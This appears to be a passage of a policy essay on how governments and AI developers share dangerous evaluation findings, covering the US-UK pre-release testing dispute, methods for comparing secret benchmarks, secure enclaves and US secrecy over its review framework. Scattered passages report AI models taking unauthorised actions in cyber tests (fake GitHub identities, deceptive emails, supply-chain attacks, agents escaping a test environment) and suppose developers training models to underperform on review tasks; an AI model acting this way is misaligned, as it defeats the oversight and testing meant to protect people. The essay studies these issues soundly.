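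Officials also had no agreed way to judge the finding. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the directive came before the classified testing process under Executive Order 14409 could have started. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft's criteria are how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first criterion. A government could still act on a finding with a low score, but would find it harder to do so without giving a reason.

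### The dispute over British testing

Britain set up UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with its American counterpart in April 2024, and later that year the two jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. UK AISI received Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and tested GPT-6 Astra shortly before OpenAI released it on September 3.

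Anthropic did not give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before releasing it on September 1. The Financial Times called this the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations had received access. Anthropic gave no public explanation, and British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

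The likely explanation emerged on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, interpreted the request as covering them. Mythos 5.1 did not reach British testers before launch, but it is less clear what happened with the other three. UK AISI could still work on models already on sale, and on September 28 it published new results on GPT-6 Astra, which attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often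 than earlier OpenAI models.

The White House wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared their models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British government responded to losing access to Mythos 5.1 by saying of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone".

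The American argument is a much stronger reason to give American defenders a head start than to keep out allied testers. A government may reasonably protect its own hospitals and power stations first. Extra testers do make a leak more likely, but allied testers could also find problems that American testers miss. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argued that UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and called the withholding of Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent".

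Testing in sequence can also exclude Britain without anyone intending it. Suppose an American review takes 30 days and a British one 21. The developer would have all the results after 30 days if both reviews started together, but only after 51 if Britain had to wait for the American review to finish. A company facing close competition may well release its model on day 31, without the British results. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time and agreeing that American officials will hear of any serious flaw first.

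The White House reversed its request after 17 days. The Telegraph broke the news on October 11, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced the next day that the institute would keep its early access. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but warned that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any outcome is.

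Britain had regained its access by early December, but UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out. A new law looks some way off, because the government wants an international agreement on safeguards before it legislates, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026). If Parliament required testing before a model could be sold in Britain, the institute would have real leverage over mass-market models, but little over one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organisations. Washington could also block the transfer of a model with another letter like the one in June.

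Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. The October reversal is weak evidence against his view, since the White House can repeat its request.

### The network of institutes and the states outside

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members can exchange testing methods, software and practical lessons, and they test models together.

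The network is poorly suited to sharing hazardous findings because it is a technical forum without a treaty or a shared system of clearances. Members would have to send classified results under their own agreements with each other, and with ten members, each of the 45 pairs would need an agreement that covered the material. The supplier of a result could also forbid recipients to pass it on. The network is still useful before a crisis, because officials who have worked on a test together will know whom to call and will understand a short warning.

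Arrangements between fewer states can allow more sharing. On October 13, 2026, the day after Narayan's announcement, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) promises more information sharing on frontier risks and capabilities, and the two will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Canada could receive Britain's own findings this way, but it would still need American consent for anything Washington had given Britain in confidence.

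A state without early access mainly loses time. By the time the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks, Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1. European defenders relying on ENISA's findings would therefore be preparing for the previous model.

Such a state also has to trust the result that others report, because it can test a model on general sale only with the safeguards on. Problems that matter only locally may also go unnoticed. An American tester has little reason to try a model against the Danish health service's software, or to check whether its safeguards work in Swahili.

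These states depend most on what developers publish. OpenAI's public warning in August about Astra reached Nairobi and London at the same time. A developer that replaces public warnings with confidential ones to a few allied states would leave most of the world worse off, even if those allies learned more.

### Warning a rival state

China's population faces many of the same dangers, and a Chinese open-weight model that helps novices make a weapon would endanger people everywhere. But a rival government might use a warning to improve its own weapons or hacking tools. That risk depends on whether the finding would teach experts anything new.

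By this measure, the 30-against-15 result is safer to share with China than a comparable cyber finding. A state with thousands of trained biologists gains little from learning that a chatbot helps beginners, and it has its own reasons to fear terrorists. American officials could tell Beijing which Chinese model helps beginners and in which broad field its filters need strengthening, without sending the task or the chat logs. By contrast, the state's own hackers could immediately use a new way to break into industrial control systems.

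A safety idea is easy to share with a rival that can work out the design itself. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States developed permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. American officials described the general idea in public, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it, but kept the designs secret. In the 1990s the United States reportedly refused to help China with similar locks, partly for fear of revealing too much about American weapons.

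The superpowers also agreed in advance on how to contact each other in an emergency. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in 1971 promised to notify each other immediately of an accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. These arrangements are a good model for reporting incidents, such as an AI agent that escapes and attacks foreign computers, but a weaker one for sharing capability findings, because neither side promised to report what its new weapons could do.

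American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the talks nor the agreement created a standing channel for test results. In 2025 China launched its own counterpart to the foreign institutes, which gives testers at those institutes someone to approach, but it isn't one of the network's ten founding members. Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 could be another opportunity, because China, Russia and the United States are all members. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A promise to report escaped AI agents would be a practical first step towards that, and nobody would have to reveal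 a test task to keep it.

Until such a channel exists, a company can contact a Chinese developer directly if export controls allow it, but it should assume that the Chinese government will read the message. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report vulnerabilities in their products to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. A warning could therefore reach Chinese officials before the maker has fixed the flaw, so the sender should help prepare the fix first wherever possible.

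## Comparing results when the tests are secret

Anyone who receives a confidential warning will want to compare it with their own results. If British testers report that one model scored 62% on a biology test, and American testers report that another scored 55% on a different test, an official can't tell which model is more dangerous. Results are comparable if people can put them on one scale and read them the same way. This is easiest if every tester uses the same questions, runs the models the same way, scores the answers by the same rule and publishes all three.

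The questions used to test for hazardous capabilities are often too dangerous to publish. Published questions also tend to end up in the text that developers use to train models, and a model may then score well only because it has seen the answers. This problem, called contamination, gives testers a reason to keep even harmless questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that testers have to keep questions from the developer too, because a tester who sends them to a company's model over the internet has shown them to the company.

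Canada's AI Safety Institute favours openness by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED. But like the Frontier Model Forum, it would withhold dangerous datasets and techniques, and it would also withhold test questions that might leak into training data. It says testers should instead explain how they made and checked a dataset, perhaps with invented examples. The institute doesn't settle how much of a test to withhold, but it thinks the share must be large because a developer can use published questions to generate similar ones for training.

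### Two testers and a reference model

Suppose tester A has 200 secret questions and tester B has 150 different ones. Model X gets 62% of A's questions right, and model Y gets 55% of B's. X looks stronger, but B's test may be harder. To find out, both testers run the same third model, called the reference. It scores 50% on A's test and 40% on B's, so B's test seems harder.

X is 12 percentage points above the reference and Y is 15 points above it. Percentage points are an awkward unit here, because a rise from 89% to 99% is a much bigger achievement than a rise from 50% to 60%. Testers can use log-odds instead, the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones:

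X: ln(0.62 / 0.38) − ln(0.50 / 0.50) ≈ 0.49

Y: ln(0.55 / 0.45) − ln(0.40 / 0.60) ≈ 0.61

This subtraction relies on the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing that *Messier* (2026) applies to AI agents. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty β, the model's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(β − θ)), so its log-odds of success are θ − β. When two models attempt the same task, subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's removes β and leaves the difference in ability. The result is exact for a single task and approximate for a test that mixes easy and hard tasks.

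Y is now ahead by 0.12, the reverse of the raw order. But both tests are short. A score of p on n questions has a standard error of about 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) in log-odds, and if the four scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is:

√(1/47.1 + 1/50 + 1/37.1 + 1/36) ≈ 0.31

The 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.72, so the results don't show that either model is ahead. The testers would need about 27 times as many questions to establish a gap this small. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat smaller than this formula implies, because X and the reference are likely to struggle with many of the same questions. Each tester can account for this overlap privately and disclose only the difference and its standard error.

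This comparison assumes that both tests measure the same skill. If A tests planning of laboratory work and B tests knowledge of facts about pathogens, a reference model that is strong on facts but weak at planning will make X look better than it should and Y look worse. The testers can't easily check for this, because neither is allowed to read the other's questions.

The reference must not have been exposed to either test. If leaked questions had raised its score on A's test from 45% to 50%, X's real lead over it would be 0.69, and X would be ahead of Y again. A flaw in the reference affects every comparison that uses it. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) links models through benchmarks that many of them have taken, so it checks those benchmarks for contamination first.

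Several reference models are better than one. With five that scored about the same, the standard error would fall from 0.31 to roughly 0.24. The testers would also get a warning if the tests measured different skills, because some references would do relatively better on A's questions and others on B's. Adding references is much easier with AI than with people. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that models can answer every question in a large bank, which human examinees can rarely do.

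Some evidence suggests that this kind of scale works. *Messier* used existing test results to estimate the abilities of 74 models, and its ranking had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. But that was a broad measure with plenty of data, and far fewer models will have taken any particular secret test of weapons knowledge.

In the 30-against-15 trial, the 100 people who had only web search already serve as a reference. The uplift over them is about 0.89 in log-odds, and another developer could put a trial of a different task on the same scale if the novices in the two trials were similar. A developer that recruited biology students would be measuring from a different baseline.

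### What each method gives away

A reference model is the most private way to link two tests. The alternatives disclose more, but some can reveal problems that a pair of scores would not.

| Method | What it discloses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Common reference model | The scores on each test | Both tests may not measure the same skill |
| A few shared questions | Those questions, to the other tester | Too few for a precise comparison |
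| Standard confidential results form | Settings, scoring and margins of error | A bad question can go unnoticed |
| Exchanged testers | Whatever the visitor sees | The visitor can't forget it |
| Trusted third party | All the questions, to one institution | A single theft exposes everything |

The best reference is a fixed version of an open-weight model. Each tester can run it on its own computers, so nobody else sees the questions, and no company can change the model between tests.

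Shared questions let testers compare X and Y directly, without a reference model, but they need many of them. With 20, the standard error would be about 0.65, and matching the 0.31 from the example would take nearly 90. A few shared questions are more useful for checking the testers themselves. If A and B give the same 20 questions to the same reference model and get very different scores, they must be running the model or marking its answers differently. The questions for this check can be harmless.

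A results form should help explain why results differ. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that testers always mark answers by the same criteria. Whether they should also use identical prompts and settings depends on their purpose, because a prompt that suits one model may bring out much less of another's ability. Two testers trying to find the most a model can do may reasonably prompt it differently, provided that they record what they did.

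The guide asks testers to record the model's version, the company serving it, whether its safeguards were on, how much reasoning it could do and how many attempts it had. A confidential form could include all of this without revealing any test questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members had not agreed on how flexible such forms should be. For secret tests, they should be fairly rigid, because readers can't consult the test to fill in missing details.

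Only someone who has read both tests can properly judge whether they measure the same skill. A tester from B could spend a week with A, read a random sample of 20 questions and report back only whether they resemble B's. This would disclose far less than exchanging the tests. The visit would be harder to arrange for a test like the NSA's classified cyber benchmark, since the visitor would need a clearance.

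A trusted third party could hold every test and run every model. *TRUCE* (2024) describes an arrangement in which both the model's owner and the test's owner rely on the third party to keep their secrets. ISED suggests a more modest role for members of the international network, which would store the questions that testers withhold from publication. Using a single institution would make the results highly comparable, but it would also repeat the same mistakes every time, and nobody else could notice them.

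### How far the method moved the score

The network has run three joint exercises that show how much results depend on who runs the tests. The exercises were mostly about method, and nearly all the tests were public, so members could investigate disagreements, which would be difficult with secret tests.

In the late 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially got 89.9%, while Britain reported 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and how much text they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

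Before that correction, the same model's scores on the same questions had differed by 6.5 percentage points, almost as much as the 7 points between X and Y. In log-odds the gap was 1.1, about nine times Y's lead over X. If the test had been secret and each institute had shared only its score, officials might have concluded that the model behaved differently in Singapore. A reference model would have removed some of the error, because the same faulty software would have lowered its score too. Some error would have remained, because a length limit lowers scores more for models that give long answers.

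A second difference in the pilot, this one deliberate, was in the instructions given to the model. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the American institute gave the model detailed instructions and asked it to reason step by step, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore's test and 73.3 in Britain's. All three scores are valid, but a government that received only the British one would have underestimated what the model could do.

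The second exercise, in early 2025, added languages and human judgement. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report how eight governments and the EU tested the safeguards of Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaking. Another AI model marked the answers, and people who knew each language then marked them again.

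The AI marker and the human markers disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Most often, the model gave a warning and then harmful information anyway, and the AI marker accepted the answer because of the warning. A question's meaning can change even when the translation is perfect. Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did.

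The cyber part of this exercise is the closest the network has come to sharing a private test. France supplied an internal benchmark, and Britain ran it on Mistral Large, with 13,000 prompts and ten attempts at each. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a common software tool and prompts agreed in advance saved much of the time that members had spent reconciling results in the pilot. The exercise showed that two allies could share a test, but because France had to let Britain see it, it did not show that they could compare results while keeping the test secret from each other.

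The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes about 1,500 tasks in nine languages on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two AI markers disagreed with human reviewers on about 23% and 28% of the tasks, and were usually more lenient. Marking an agent is harder than marking a chatbot because the reviewer has to follow everything the agent did.

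In the cyber part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office changed one setting at a time to find out which ones mattered. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any other setting. Both models did far worse on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges, than on the 79 tasks of Intercode. A raw cyber score therefore means very little to someone who doesn't know how hard the test was.

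Changing the prompt, removing a tool, or doubling the amount of text an agent could process from 2.5 million tokens to 5 million had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the performance of one of the two models, but the report and UK AISI's online summary differ on which one. The report is probably right because it has the fuller data. Neither document names the models, so an outsider can't rerun the test to check.

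The number of attempts could distort a comparison much more than these settings. On Intercode, each model had mixed results on about half of the tasks, succeeding in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task, a tester who reports the average will record 30%, while one who counts the task as solved after any success in ten attempts will record it as solved about 97% of the time. Both could honestly enter their result under "success rate" on a form, so the form has to specify which measure to use.

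The agents also ran into faults in the test environment, such as missing files, in 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. Outsiders can't look for such faults in a secret test as they can in a public one, so the tester has to find them itself, and it has less reason to look hard when the score is about what it expected.

### Fixing a test in advance

A recipient may also worry that a tester changed its questions after seeing a score it didn't like. The tester can rule this out with a hash function, without showing anyone the questions in advance. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and changing even one comma in the file gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string under SHA-256, a widely used hash function.

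For tester A's 200 questions, it would work like this:

1. A puts the questions, answers and scoring rule into one file and adds a long random number.
2. A calculates the file's hash and sends it to B before testing any model.
3. A runs the test and reports the score.
4. If a dispute arises, A gives the file to an auditor whom both sides trust. The auditor calculates the hash again, and if it matches, the file is unchanged.

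The random number prevents guessing. Without it, someone who suspected what a short file contained could hash each possibility until one matched.

*MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of calculations in medical physics, uses hashes in this way. It publishes one hash for the 1,200 hidden questions and others for the software that sets their wording and marks the answers. A program generates the questions from a secret key, so if they leak, a new key will produce a new set of the same kind. This works well for calculations, where a program can change the numbers, but generating 200 new questions about a dangerous laboratory procedure would be much harder.

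If A doesn't want to show the auditor everything, it could instead send a separate hash for each of the 200 questions and let the auditor choose 10 to inspect. If A had altered 20 questions, the auditor would have about a 66% chance of finding at least one of them.

A hash can't show that the questions are good, or that A used them to produce the score it reported. A dishonest tester could also send hashes for five versions of a test and later reveal only the most convenient version, so recipients should insist on one hash per test and keep a list of the hashes.

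*Hashmarks* (2023) proposes a more ambitious use, in which experts publish hazardous questions but hash the answers. Anyone who already knows an answer can hash it and check for a match, while everyone else is supposed to learn nothing. The method uses a slow hash function to discourage guessing. But the experts can't add a secret random number, because then others couldn't check their answers. If the answer is one of 1,000 known chemicals and each guess takes a second, an attacker will find it in under 17 minutes. The published questions would also still risk drawing attention to dangerous topics.

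A developer could go further and prove its score mathematically. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) uses short proofs to show that a model produced certain results. Others can check these proofs without seeing the model. A company could share only the hash of a private test and prove that its new model did better on the test than its previous one. As the paper acknowledges, a score on a private test means nothing by itself. Readers would also need evidence about what the test contains, which further proofs could partly supply.

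### Testing inside a secure enclave

Hashes guard against later changes to the test, but someone still has to run the test on the model. Usually either the developer sees the questions or the tester gets the model. A secure enclave can avoid both. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

In the procedure that *Double Blind Evals* describes, the tester and the developer agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. The enclave's chip uses secret numbers that the manufacturer built in to sign a list of hashes of all the software running in the enclave. Each side compares the list with the software it expects and stops if anything differs.

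The developer then sends in its model and the tester sends in its questions, both encrypted. Each side also submits the code it wants to run and reviews the other's. Either side can hide parts of its code that are trade secrets, but the enclave limits the hidden parts to approved operations that can't send data outside. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results to the agreed people and shuts down.

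*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first trial between a developer and a government tester, which the nonprofit OpenMined ran with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of UK AISI's test. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on the same call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run. That is encouraging for a five-row test, but lawyers and security staff would take much longer over a real one.

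In 2026 Google DeepMind let outsiders test a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in the same way. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, ran one test with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered subjects including weapons, cyber attacks and violent crime. Singapore's institute ran a second test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers never saw the model's weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers.

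AVERI still had to place considerable trust in Google. An enclave is secure as long as the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer don't work together to break it, but here the cloud company was also the model's developer. Google's own services checked the signed list of software, and AVERI couldn't inspect all of the model's code because rewriting it to allow this would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knowingly accepted these limitations. An independent cloud company and an independent checking service would make the next test more convincing.

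The Gemini model was also small enough to run on a single chip. The largest models need many chips, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trustworthy result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. The timing of messages between chips could also leak details of the model. NIST has since begun working with OpenMined's software, and that work may show whether government testers can use enclaves routinely.

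Even a perfect enclave doesn't settle who should read the model's answers. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked them, so they would have seen any instructions for making a weapon. The two sides could instead have an AI model mark the answers inside the enclave and release only a score. But in the network's exercises, AI markers were too unreliable to replace people and tended to be too lenient. For now, at least one person should read a sample of the answers, and the developer will also need to see some of them to fix the model.

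## Checking a channel that the public cannot see

Hashes and enclaves help two testers trust each other's results, but they do little for a hospital, a legislator or a small AI company outside the exchange. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a confidential channel works well or whether anyone uses it. In the United States, they had less information for judging this at the end of 2026 than at the start.

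### How American testing became less public

On June 9, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials who told CAISI to pause, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account from unnamed sources. The administration was increasingly worried that people could use models such as Anthropic's Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share results within the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the pause may also have been about who was in charge.

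Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he supported the administration's security aims but asked it to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". CAISI had found significant security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd argued that publishing those findings helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. He cited the Journal's article as his source for the halt, so he may have learned of it from the newspaper.

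Despite the halt, CAISI and UK AISI released a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on July 23. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a chart, with margins of error, of how often Kimi K3 and other models could turn a known flaw into a working attack. CAISI may have a good reason to publish on a Chinese model and hold back on American ones, since American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence. But if it publishes only on foreign competitors, readers can more easily dismiss its reports as advertising. ABC News' description of CAISI in November suggests that the halt otherwise remained in place.

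On August 3 a White House official said that the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release was complete. The executive order classifies the cyber benchmark but not the framework, and the official didn't claim that the framework was secret. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through the framework the next day with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not plan to publish it.

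A rough outline of the framework has since leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready to launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the developer's employees may have limited use of it. Open-weight models appear to be outside the scheme. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly rules out any restriction on open models after release.

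Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported industry concerns that companies that officials had not briefed might decline to take part because they knew too little about the framework. This would defeat the framework's purpose, because a voluntary review can find dangers only in the models that developers submit. Developers of open models didn't know whether they could submit one, and some feared losing customers to closed models that looked "government-approved". Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know whether a foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access. This mattered to allies, as the request to keep new models from British testers showed seven weeks later.

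### Sixty withheld pages

Protect Democracy's lawsuit over Gold Eagle also sought the framework. The White House science office first responded within two weeks, sending 132 pages, nearly all of them greyed out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them beyond the names of two officials involved. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms for joining Gold Eagle, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both programmes.

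On October 30 the government refused to release any of it, despite an agreement with the nonprofit in September, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. The refusal came with an index describing each record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the details:

| Record | Pages | Government's grounds |
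|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", July 31 | 7 | National security, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, internal deliberation and legal advice |
| Draft executive order discussing legal authority, May 24 | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners, June 25 to September 17 | 46 | National security, the same Act, confidential business information |

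The national security claim is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The exemption covers only information that the government has properly classified. Officials can classify a record after somebody requests it, though under stricter rules, so they may have classified the framework since then. If they had classified it earlier, the company representatives at the August briefing should have needed clearances to see it.

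The claim about internal deliberation looks reasonable for the draft order but weak for the framework. This protection mainly covers advice that officials receive before a decision, and the framework is the decision. In *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users* (2001), the Supreme Court also refused to treat documents as internal when an agency had exchanged them with outsiders with their own interests at stake. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft of the framework.

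The index lists no terms for joining Gold Eagle. The terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds as of early November, and the framework was apparently still unpublished a month later.

### The case for secrecy

The White House has barely defended its decision in public, but it could make a good case. An organisation with early access to a model like Mythos has something that foreign intelligence services badly want. Tech Policy Press put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August. Some of them are probably much easier to break into than the developer, so the argument for hiding Gold Eagle's participants from spies applies here too. The government also says it drew the names from customer lists that AI companies had supplied in confidence. If it released the names, the companies might not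 supply the next list.

Publishing the exact threshold for a review would encourage developers to stop just short of it. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the published limits. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on the tasks that trigger a review. Publishing the framework's security rules might also help a thief, since they may describe how the government and the developer protect a model during those 30 days.

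Even a short CAISI report on an unreleased model could confirm that a dangerous ability is within reach, and readers could combine several such reports. Pausing publication in June while agencies decided what was safe to publish would have been a sensible precaution. Secrecy also lets officials correct a new procedure quickly, without a public dispute over each change.

Most of the critics are asking for something else, however. In its complaint, Protect Democracy states that it does not want the classified benchmarks or thresholds. It wants the procedure, the participants and the criteria for access, and most of that would be of little use to an attacker:

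| Information | What an attacker gains | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and exact threshold | A list of hard steps, or a way to avoid review | Testers, and someone who checks their work |
| Names of trusted partners | Targets for a break-in | Congress and auditors |
| Criteria for choosing partners | Almost nothing | Any hospital or company that wants access |
| Steps, deadlines and appeals | Almost nothing | Every developer |
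| Legal authority | Nothing | Congress, courts and developers |
| Number of reviews and their outcomes | Very little | Everyone |

Keeping the criteria for choosing trusted partners secret does the most damage. If partners come only from AI companies' customer lists, a rural hospital that has never bought a frontier model may have no way to join, however much it needs to prepare. Outsiders also can't tell whether officials chose a partner for security reasons or as a political favour. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that this administration hasn't earned the benefit of the doubt, because it has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology. Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department makes that a fair concern, though nobody has shown that officials chose trusted partners for political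 reasons.

Secret rules also make it harder for other testers to decide what to work on. These testers can't know whether the government's review checks for AI agents that escape a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, so they may duplicate its work or leave that risk untested.

Tech Policy Press points to export controls as a better model. For decades the government published limits, such as the length of an encryption key, so companies knew which products needed a licence, but it kept its assessment methods classified. Companies will design around a published limit, as Nvidia did with its chips. But the government could use a public limit only to decide which models to test, and keep the tests secret. It could also change the limit, as it did for chips in 2023.

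The government therefore has a strong case for withholding the tests and the partners' names, but a weak one for withholding nearly everything else. Its claim that no part of the 60 pages could be separated and released is particularly hard to believe. The framework should at least contain some definitions and deadlines, which officials could release after blacking out the passages on security.

### What Britain published in December

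The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests many of the same models as CAISI and still publishes results. On December 1 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) records that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The institute had strengthened the network's defences and not planted a way in. It tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off and warned that the results don't describe the public versions.

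Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and that its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. The institute disclosed this mistake, which it would not have done if it wanted only to impress people.

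Twelve successes in twelve attempts is strong evidence, but it doesn't prove that the model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). When a tester reports on "completed" runs, readers should also check how many runs didn't finish, because a run that stops halfway is also a failure.

From these facts, a company's security chief can conclude that breaking into a moderately secure network may soon be cheap. The chief doesn't need to know the route the models took, which is the detail most likely to help an attacker. The results don't cover other developers' models, which the institute expects to test later, so readers can't tell whether only OpenAI's models have this ability. A rival developer that already knows may have told only the Frontier Model Forum or told no one.

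The report on GPT-6 Astra came out 89 days after OpenAI released the model, so it was easier to publish than a finding about an unreleased model. The report is good evidence against a blanket halt, because CAISI tests released models too, but it doesn't settle what CAISI should say about a model that hasn't been released.

UK AISI was also fairly open about the incident in its own cyber testing in July. It counted 19 unauthorised actions by AI models, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. On October 1 UK AISI described the security changes it had made and the work that remained, so outsiders can later check whether it finished.

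### People who can read the secret evidence

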